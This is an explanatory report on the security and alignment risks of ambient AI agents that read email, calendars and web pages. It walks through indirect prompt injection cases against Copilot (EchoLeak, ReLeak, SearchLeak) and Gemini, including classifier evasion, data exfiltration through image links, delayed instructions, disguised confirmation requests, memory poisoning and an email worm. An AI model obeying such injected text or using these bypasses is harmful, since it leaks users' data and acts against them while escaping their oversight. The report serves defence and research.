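# Ambient AI agents that read untrusted content: security costs, alignment costs and defences

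## What ambient agents read, and why reading exposes them

An ambient agent is an AI assistant that reads a user's incoming content continuously or on a schedule, without a request for each item. Unlike a chatbot, which responds to questions, it works through the inbox, the calendar and a set of web pages while its user does something else. It is built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Other software connects the model to the user's accounts and to tools such as "send email" or "create event".

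Ambient agents mostly do three jobs. They sort messages by ranking them by importance or filing them away, summarize long threads and full inboxes, and prefill replies or calendar entries, which means drafting them for the user to approve. All three jobs require the agent to read what other people wrote. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to its inbox, and anyone can publish a web page. This material is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than the user or operator could have written.

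Untrusted content is a risk because current language models cannot reliably tell instructions they should follow from text they should only process. A stranger can therefore email a user instructions meant for the assistant, and the assistant may follow them.

### Products in 2026

Google offers several ambient agents. AI Inbox, a view in Gmail, puts urgent updates and tasks first. Since May 2026 it has also drafted replies to messages that need a quick answer, as Kim announced in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (2026). Google introduced Daily Brief the same week in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Once a user opts in, Daily Brief collects news from Gmail and events from Calendar in the background, ranks them by the user's goals and suggests next steps.

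Gemini Spark, which Google launched alongside Daily Brief, can also act. It runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user closes their laptop or locks their phone. For the Australian launch in July, Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) described a parent who has Spark sort scattered school emails to avoid missing a permission slip deadline. Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, explains that users can schedule a task to start at a set time or in response to an event, such as a delayed flight.

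Google renamed Spark "Tasks" in October 2026. A month later, the company made it free for users in six countries and let it phone businesses, book appointments and make purchases (Steele, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, 2026). *Put Gemini to work for you* (Josh Woodward, 2026), Google's announcement of the change, also announced deeper integration into Workspace, the company's suite of email, calendar and document tools. In an example on Google's current product page, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, a user asks Tasks to scan their inbox every Monday at nine, recap the week's mail, write a prioritized to-do list and block out working time in the calendar. This is a standing instruction, a rule the user sets once and the agent applies to later content.

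OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers or on a cheap rented server, connect to their email and messaging accounts, and then largely leave alone. Mithun MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw setup reads his Gmail and summarizes the previous day's important messages. OpenClaw works in the background through "heartbeats", which are runs that start every 30 minutes by default, day and night. A sample configuration in the documentation has the agent check for urgent unread email at every heartbeat and scan the calendar every two hours. Hermes Agent, a similar open-source project from the company Nous Research, also has heartbeats.

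### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a user has asked for a morning summary of unread mail. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the messages. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. When the model has tools, some of the text it produces may be a tool call, which the software carries out. Labels may mark where the emails begin and end, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them. If an email contains a command addressed to the assistant, that command can influence the prediction in the same way as the user's request, and the model may then write a tool call that the sender wanted.

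This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content an agent will read so that the agent follows them instead of its user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the assistant's input box. Greshake and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model and lets the model call other services, an attacker can reach the application's users remotely. They drew on computer security to classify the resulting weaknesses, then demonstrated attacks on test applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

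SQL injection is an older attack that looks much the same, but it has a fix. Suppose a website looks up customers by name and builds each database query by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the query's structure first, leaving a gap for the name, and the database then fills the gap with the visitor's text, which it can treat only as a name. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and have since become rare because programmers adopted parameterized queries and safer defaults.

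In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models lack the separation between instructions and values that lets programmers secure a database. A model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to favour some instructions over others, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does, and that filters for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

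The methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but how much less depends on the attacker. *Prompt injection*, a page in OpenClaw's security documentation, describes how the software wraps outside text in markers that label it as untrusted. The software also removes strings that some models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn, since part of an email containing such a string could otherwise be mistaken for the assistant's or the system's words. The same page cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates for four 2025 models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. It also cites published success rates above 80 percent for attackers who adapt to the defence they face.

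David C proposed thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. An inbox assistant fits this description because it has the user's access to mail, files and contacts, and it reads text from people who have none of that access. On this view, the worst case is the damage an attacker could do with the agent's tools. David C also passed on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools its user would give a stranger. Most ambient agents instead keep their full permissions while they read. OpenClaw, for example, can start a run for each incoming Gmail message. It gives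 each message a separate conversation, but the agent keeps its usual tools and its access to the user's workspace.

### Three conditions for data theft

Successful injection does not always lead to stolen data. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three conditions that together make theft possible:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent takes in untrusted content;
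- the agent can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if all three conditions hold. The agent must have access to private data, read content from someone other than its user so that the attacker can influence it, and be able to send the data out.

An inbox assistant can meet all three from the day its user connects it. The mailbox supplies the first two because it holds the user's correspondence and accepts text from anybody. The ability to send or forward messages supplies the third. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes an attack in which an unknown sender's email carries hidden instructions, and the agent collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. Removing the agent's ability to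 send email would not always prevent a leak. An agent that opens web addresses can leak data by writing it into an address, because the site's owner sees every address that visitors request. Some developers therefore stop their agents from automatically fetching any address that is not already in a public index.

An agent with access to a mailbox can also expose the user's other accounts. Many online services reset a forgotten password by emailing a link to the account holder, and the essay *Agentic Email* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the agent could request such a link, intercept it and take over the account. The essay describes a user who removes the third condition by giving the agent read-only access to the mail and no internet connection, though the assistant can then do far less. The agent writes its proposed replies to a plain text file, where formatting can't hide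 instructions, and a person reviews them.

Removing either of the other conditions also makes the agent less useful. The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting an email agent to trusted senders, or to part of the inbox. Limiting a sorting agent to trusted senders gives up much of its benefit, because users most want help picking out important mail when they don't know the sender. The three conditions also apply only to data theft. Google lets Spark cancel and reschedule calendar events, and an attacker who got it to cancel one would do harm without any data leaving the account.

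### What changes when reading is continuous

A chatbot that opens a single web page on request can fall to the same attack, but an ambient agent is more exposed, most plainly because it reads more. An agent asked for a daily digest, rather than about one message, reads whatever has arrived, including mail the user would have deleted unopened. OpenClaw's default interval comes to 48 runs a day. This makes a zero-click attack possible, meaning one that works without the victim opening or clicking anything the attacker sent. The attacker can also try again the next day with different wording, so even a small chance of success per message adds up. Google states that its agent does not read email "indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. The user does set the schedule, but has less control over the individual messages the agent reads. Google's own Monday example covers all the mail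 of the past week, and the senders decided what was in it.

Continuous reading also makes it harder to check an agent's actions against its task. If a user asks an assistant to find the time of a flight and it starts forwarding invoices, the mismatch is plain, and a separate program could detect it. Google relies partly on this kind of check, restricting Spark's browsing to websites and actions relevant to the task. The check is much less useful when the agent has a standing instruction to deal with anything urgent, because forwarding an invoice might be the right response to an urgent email. OpenClaw's default heartbeat prompt, which its developers describe as "intentionally broad", is meant to have the agent review the inbox, calendar, reminders and queued work and raise whatever needs attention. If the user has not written a checklist, the run goes ahead anyway and the model decides what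 to do.

How much is lost depends on the instruction. One of Google's examples for Spark, checking monthly credit card statements for new subscription fees, is narrow enough that an outgoing email to a stranger would stand out. But broad permissions are hard to avoid in recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum discusses giving an agent each permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it straight afterwards. The Forum acknowledges in its brief that this fits poorly with recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox, which are among the main reasons for having an agent.

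Google tells users on its Spark help page that their active supervision is the most important protection they have. It also warns that if a schedule runs while they are offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action. It is hard to supervise a product whose appeal is that it works while the laptop is closed, although Spark does ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Google advises users to keep sensitive work out of scheduled tasks, but someone who wants help with a full inbox can hardly follow that advice, because the inbox itself is sensitive.

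Open-source agents make their background work even less visible, because nobody wants a message every half hour saying that nothing happened. When an OpenClaw heartbeat finds nothing that needs attention, the software drops the reply and leaves both the prompt and the acknowledgment out of the chat history, though the underlying transcript can retain them. Hermes Agent can also end a scheduled run without sending a message, as Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains. Users of either agent see the alerts the model chose to raise, but have no routine reason to look at the runs in which it raised none. Asking for approval more often would involve users more, but only up to a point. People who face many requests may click through them, and the Forum warns that this can create an illusion of oversight.

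Finally, an agent may retain what it reads. Many agents keep notes or records of earlier conversations, and text from a stranger's email can end up in them. According to the Forum, an agent with corrupted memory can carry a false premise forward indefinitely and act on it long after the original source is gone. Stored text can also contain commands. MITRE (2026), a US research organization that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer in which a single web page left lasting instructions in OpenClaw's later prompts.

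*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on attacks against agents. It identifies persistence as the strongest recent trend in one branch of that research, the study of how input comes to control an agent. The survey traces prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning to one structural cause, a failure to keep separate things apart. On that account, a poisoned memory involves the same failure as an injected email, but the harmful text is now in the agent's own records, where a later run has less reason to treat it as foreign.

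### Security costs and alignment costs

The harm from reading untrusted content takes two forms. The first, a security cost, is the added risk that private data will be disclosed or an unauthorized action taken. For example, the Forum's email agent gathers sensitive messages and forwards them to a stranger. Google lists other examples for Spark, including private information being posted on a public website and compromised software being installed on the remote computer the agent uses. In each case something happens that the user did not permit, and an investigator with good logs could identify when it happened.

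An alignment cost is the added risk that the agent's advice, priorities or memory serve whoever wrote the content it reads instead of its user. An example from David C shows how this differs from a security cost, though he uses it to illustrate injection in general. A recruiter has a model score each CV against the job requirements, and one applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. If the model complies, no data leaves the company and the agent stays within its role of scoring CVs. But the score now reflects the applicant's wishes, and the recruiter, who cannot see the hidden line, has no particular reason to doubt it.

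The same thing can happen in an inbox without any hidden command. A sender may write "final notice" above a sales offer to catch a busy reader's attention, and an agent that ranks mail by apparent urgency may put such emails near the top every morning. Alignment costs are harder to measure than security costs because this kind of influence is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion. They are also harder to prevent by restricting what an agent can do. The offline, read-only assistant in *Agentic Email* cannot send out anyone's data, but a stranger's message can still influence which emails it ranks first and what replies it suggests.

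## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data stolen through incoming email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee types a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and chats for relevant material. It is only partly an ambient agent, because it waits for a question. But its searches include emails from strangers that the employee may never have opened, and security researchers have repeatedly shown that one such email could make Copilot send company data to an outsider.

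### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported the best-known of these attacks to Microsoft in January 2025. The team named it EchoLeak and made it public on June 11, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed in the public register of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the whole attack chain.

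The attacker starts by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft screens incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognize instructions aimed at Copilot. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning an AI.

The attack proceeds only when Copilot retrieves the email. Each question a user asks triggers a search, and Copilot adds the best matches to the model's prompt. Searches of this kind often represent texts as points in a mathematical space, where texts on similar topics lie close together. A short email occupies one point, so only questions near that point would retrieve it. The researchers therefore wrote one long email that the search system would split into pieces. They gave each piece a heading on a common workplace topic, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions underneath.

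They had also considered a subtler method, altering characters in copies of a passage, which would scatter the copies widely across the search space. A language model might still understand them. In a test on one of OpenAI's text-matching models, such changes could lower a passage's similarity to the original to 0.7, where identical texts score 1. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" were more similar to each other than that. But the researchers did not know which matching model Copilot used, and the plain headings turned out to be enough.

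Once retrieved, the email sat in the prompt beside private material, which could include the chat history and any files or messages Copilot had fetched. It contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organization makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent.

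Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, that Copilot could not send email on its own. Aim Labs instead got the data out through the answer on the employee's screen. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed links written in a notation that places the address apart from the link text. The employee would have had to click such a link, so the researchers switched to an image, because a browser requests an image's address automatically.

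The last barrier was the browser, which would load images only from a list of approved domains, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers looked for an approved service that would fetch an outside address on request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, which Teams uses for previews, needed no action from the employee. The employee might notice only a broken image, and the email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email as a source.

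### What "zero-click" means here

The employee had to ask Copilot something for the attack to work, but did not have to open the email or click anything. Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally, for example to summarize recent mail, and in their account the victim's question comes after the email arrives and before the leak. Ravia writes that the attack does not rely on "specific user behavior", in the sense that many ordinary questions would have worked. The employee could not have known which ones would retrieve the attacker's email.

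The official severity scores follow the same convention, which does not count ordinary use of the assistant as user interaction. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), both records describe a flaw that requires no user interaction.

A fully ambient agent could run on a schedule instead of waiting for a user's question. An agent that scans the inbox every Monday would retrieve the attacker's email along with everything else, so the email would not need the headings. But EchoLeak's method of sending data out would have been less reliable in that setting, because it needed a browser to display Copilot's answer, and no image would load if nobody opened the Monday summary.

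### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the same team disclosed three attacks, two of which did not need a browser to display anything. By then Cato Networks had bought Aim Security, and the team had become Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented the three as successors to EchoLeak. In all three, an email arrives, the employee later asks an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacks differ in how the data leaves.

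In the first method, Copilot wrote confidential information into an image's address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, Microsoft's search service Bing fetched the address from the attacker's server. EchoLeak sent data out in a similar way, but through Teams instead of Bing. Bing's domains were already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

The second method used Copilot's ability to create documents. The instructions made it save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Microsoft's servers then sent the data out when they processed the saved file in the background. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the team's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

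For the third, the researchers used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the system. Microsoft states in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review.

All three methods could steal the same data because Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions. That data includes work emails, chats and files, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, although Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those agents.

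Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. An attacker could automate the search in the same way, so it would take less effort to keep trying until one attempt got past a filter.

### SearchLeak, which needed a click

Six months before ReLeak, the security firm Varonis disclosed an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that used a similar Bing relay. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker could chain three flaws to steal emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. Copilot treated text in a link's address as a search request, so an employee who clicked the attacker's link ran the attacker's request with the employee's own access. The other two flaws were conventional web bugs, one of them a timing error in how the page handled HTML.

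SearchLeak and ReLeak's image method attacked the same product and got data out in much the same way, so comparing them shows what passive reading adds. SearchLeak's attacker had to persuade someone to click, which gives a company some chance to intervene through staff training or link filters. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out, so filters were unlikely to help much. ReLeak's attacker didn't have to persuade anyone, so an employee who never clicked links from strangers was as exposed as a careless one, provided both used Copilot.

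The attacker loses control over timing, because instructions in an email run only when the user asks Copilot a question that retrieves that email, whereas a click runs them immediately. An agent that reads the whole inbox on a schedule would largely remove this disadvantage.

Microsoft scored SearchLeak's severity at 6.5, citing the required click as a mitigating factor, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, judging that it needed no interaction, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much harder an attack becomes in practice when it requires a click.

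### What the patches closed

The table compares the five methods. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

| Attack | What the user did | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Image fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Request relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Asked Copilot a question | Direct connection from the sandbox | September 17, 2026 |
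| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Asked Copilot a question | Background processing of a saved file | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Asked Copilot a question | Image fetched through Bing | November 15, 2026 |

Microsoft received the ReLeak reports between July 29 and August 20, so the image flaw stayed open for at least twelve weeks after the company learned of it. Microsoft probably blocked the three ways of getting data out one at a time, since it patched them on different dates. All three relied on the model obeying a stranger's email, so fixing that weakness in September would have stopped the other two methods as well. According to Cato, as Faisal relays it, the model's confusion was the underlying weakness, and Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three methods. Cato's team concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato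 sells AI security products and has an interest in that conclusion, but the run of similar flaws supports it.

The repairs after EchoLeak seem to have been more mixed. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, which makes one route harder to use. They also report, less firmly, new options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. Such an option reduces the confusion because the model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives, but Copilot also misses any useful information in that email.

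Similar flaws predate EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Other companies have been affected too. ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers, used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature collect data from a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. When EchoLeak became public, Willison wrote that a dozen products had already had the same general kind of flaw.

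They return partly because assistants keep gaining useful features, such as displaying images, saving documents and running code, and each of these can cause one server to contact another. Data theft needs an outward channel, so closing an exit stops the attacks that depend on it, and rules limiting what each feature may do can close several exits at once. But an attacker needs only one exit, so Microsoft has to find them all, including those in older services, such as Teams previews, that its engineers built for other purposes.

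Reddy and Gujral propose a more drastic separation, in which Copilot would never use mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. EchoLeak would then fail even if attackers still had ways to get data out. But Copilot would be less useful to employees whose internal projects involve outsiders, because the answer to a question about a delayed delivery may depend on an email from a new supplier. The proposal is untested, as Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack.

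### Whether real attackers used these flaws

There is no public evidence that criminals or spies used EchoLeak or ReLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. When Cato published its findings on ReLeak, it said it knew of no victims or real attacks. Microsoft's statement is stronger because the company runs the Teams service that relayed EchoLeak's requests and could look for traces there, while Cato has no comparable view of Microsoft's customers.

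The lack of reported victims is only moderately reassuring, because victims would have had trouble noticing such a theft. In EchoLeak, the browser contacted a Microsoft address, as it routinely does, and Copilot's answer did not cite the email. ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from the assistant's own servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or the company's monitoring.

### Messages that spread themselves

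EchoLeak took data from one employee at a time. If an assistant can also send mail, an injected instruction might cause it to forward the same message to everyone in the address book. If the recipients' assistants followed the instruction too, the message would keep spreading without anyone passing it on. Security researchers call a program that copies itself this way a worm.

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an AI email worm in a laboratory and named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Their test email contained text that led an AI email assistant to repeat the text in its reply, which carried it to the next assistant. The text could also make the assistant include personal data from the mailbox. They used assistants set up for the experiment, so their test shows that the mechanism can work but not how far the worm would spread among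 commercial products.

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, security writer Daniel Miessler forecast in August 2026 that the first big AI hack could take this form. He expects openly available models to match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027, about when many people will be connecting agents to their email and texts. An attacker with a long list of addresses could then send out injections that work on several leading models, with instructions to export data and forward the message.

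A worm keeps spreading only if each infected mailbox infects more than one other on average. Suppose a typical user has 200 contacts, and one in ten of them has an agent that reads all incoming mail and can send messages without approval. At the success rates in the public contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites, 0.5 to 8.5 percent, each infected mailbox would infect between 0.1 and 1.7 others, so a worm could spread even at a modest success rate if enough agents can send mail freely. The true figure could be higher, because the contest rates average over many attempts and a worm's author would use only the most effective message.

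That last condition is the weakest part of the forecast. Gemini Spark asks its user before it sends a message, so the worm stops spreading from any user who refuses. The injection would also have to work across products with different models and filters, whereas Aim Labs built EchoLeak's chain around details specific to Copilot. The companies that run most mailboxes could easily notice thousands of similar emails, and they can change their assistants centrally, as Microsoft did. Miessler offers no evidence that anyone has compiled the target lists he imagines, and his dates depend on how quickly people give agents these permissions.

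He also describes a quieter version in which the attacker picks fewer targets, steals passwords and uses them without publishing anything. This could go unnoticed for much longer than a mass leak, which would prompt everyone to change their passwords. An attacker with a short list of targets can simply email each one, as in EchoLeak, without needing a worm.

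## Google Gemini: calendar invitations that trigger actions

The attacks on Copilot stole data, but *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that text from a stranger can also make an assistant act, sometimes on physical objects. Using their own accounts, the researchers sent meeting invitations that made Google's Gemini delete calendar events, switch on a boiler and start a video call. They tested Gemini in early 2025, when it mostly responded to users' questions. Gemini Spark, which can run on a schedule, came out a year later.

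### From the invitation to the assistant

The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a meeting invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. Google warns that the "known senders" setting can reveal to people that they are not in the user's contacts, which may discourage some users from choosing it. That setting also would not stop a boss, a spouse or a former friend, all of whom the researchers list as possible attackers.

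The attack takes effect only when the user asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini then fetches the events and adds their titles, including the attacker's, to the model's prompt. The researchers worded the attacker's title to look like the end of the list followed by a new instruction. The user might never see this title. According to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*, the assistant displayed only the first five events and hid the rest behind a "Show more" button, but the model read them all.

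The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim only has to do something most people do several times a day. They predicted a zero-click version against software that automatically runs a model on whatever arrives, such as Apple's notification summaries. An agent that checks the calendar every morning would be exposed in the same way.

### From the calendar to other tools

Google had already built some separation into Gemini. One model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialist agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. A specialist cannot start another specialist, and its working context stays private. But it must return its results to the orchestrator. The Calendar agent's results included the attacker's event title, so the instructions in it reached the component that could call every tool.

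Google also stopped injected text from immediately starting an unrelated agent, according to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). The researchers got around this with a delay, a technique security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. In the invitation's title, they instructed Gemini to wait for the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you, and then act. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which turned on the boiler.

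On Android phones, the attack could also reach other apps. Gemini's Utilities agent can open web addresses, so the researchers had it open a page on their server, which revealed the phone's rough location and started a file download. Another address opened Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. The researchers also stole data by having Gemini put the titles of six meetings into a web address and open it. They took an email's subject line in much the same way.

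These are demonstrations, so they show that the attacks worked but give no attack success rate.

### The risk ratings

Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and describe their own experiments for 11 of them. They extrapolate from their other attacks or rely on earlier work for the remaining three, which are phishing, a self-spreading worm and disinformation stored in Gemini's memory.

The researchers rated each scenario with a method adapted from a standard for car cybersecurity. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Five cover what the attacker needs (equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time), and the sixth covers how much the victim has to do. Most of the attacks scored 2.5 for likelihood, or "very likely", because someone with a computing degree and a laptop could prepare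 one in less than a day.

| Scenarios | Rating before | Estimated rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, boiler, lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

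Ten of the 14 scenarios rate high or above, which is 71 percent, although the abstract gives 73.

The "after" ratings are a forecast of the effect of five protections that the researchers recommend, including stricter isolation between agents, limits on chaining tools, and user confirmation for actions that involve outside data. The researchers did not rerun their attacks against Google's repairs. They assumed that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold at which an attack stops counting as "unlikely". One more point on any factor except opportunity, which already had the maximum score, would have raised the video, window and email attacks from medium to high.

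### Google's repairs and a second attack

The researchers reported the attacks on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google extended user confirmation to risky operations involving Workspace data, several apps at once or connected devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. It called the attacks "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had carried them out on the live product.

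In August 2025 SafeBreach reported a way around these defences. The attack began with a phone notification, so anyone who could send the victim a text or chat message could try it. The old delayed instruction now failed every time. By trial and error, SafeBreach's researcher inferred that Google's software checked whether the user's reply plausibly answered Gemini's latest question. The injected text therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a form the user would not notice or understand, alongside a harmless question that the user heard and answered. The software treated the user's "yes" as permission for the hidden request.

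This worked for opening windows and starting Zoom calls. It also worked for saving false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduling a daily task to read the user's recent messages, both of which the calendar attack had failed to do. In November 2025 Google confirmed that an improved classifier blocked the attacks. The researcher had not needed a cluster of processors or months of preparation, which suggests that the 2025 forecast was optimistic, at least for the defences Google deployed. Google has written that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

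### Gemini Spark's safeguards

Unlike Gemini in early 2025, Spark can start reading without the user asking a question. Google describes its safeguards on the Spark help page.

Users choose which apps Spark can use. The page describes Workspace as a single connected service that includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs, though Kaspersky reports that Gemini's settings let users revoke access to parts of it, such as the calendar. Disconnecting an app limits what an attacker can reach. But an assistant that manages mail and appointments needs the inbox and calendar, so attackers can still reach the assistant through them.

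Spark is also designed to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, makes purchases, changes the user's data, edits shared documents, submits web forms or signs in to a site with the user's Google account. Before starting a browsing task, it lets the user review its plan and asks for permission. It may pause and have the user take over the browser to enter passwords or payment details. A panel beside each task lists the steps completed and the files Spark has read or updated.

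As described, this covers the most harmful steps in the calendar attacks. But Google promises confirmation only for "certain actions" and gives examples instead of a full list. It also makes an exception for bulk changes to private to-do items in Google Tasks, which Spark can make without asking. Google says the safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks, and the page gives no attack success rates for them.

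### How well people review requests

User confirmation has an advantage over a classifier because the user only has to notice that they never asked for the action, while a classifier has to recognize an attack however it is worded. Someone who has just thanked Gemini for reading out their calendar would probably say no if Gemini clearly asked whether to open the windows. But the defence depends on the user reading the request, and experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often approve things they shouldn't.

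The worst results come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. That could just mean that nearly all requests are harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

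This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reviewing them closely. It does not prove fatigue, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had no real project to protect, and Anthropic published the figures while promoting an automatic replacement for human approval.

People did better with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action still approved 40 percent of those seven. Some of these approvals were sensible, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport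 to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they approved 32 percent. About a third of the participants let the assistant read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Asking less often did not make people more careful. For a second group, a model screened the actions and showed participants ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46 percent of those seven. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group saw about 11 requests per person, compared with 18 for those who reviewed everything, so the number of requests can't explain the difference. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which makes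 the comparison less reliable. The sessions also involved only about two minutes of decisions, too short to show how people would respond to months of requests.

Outside the laboratory, many people avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent begin with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing file problems. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking permission. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

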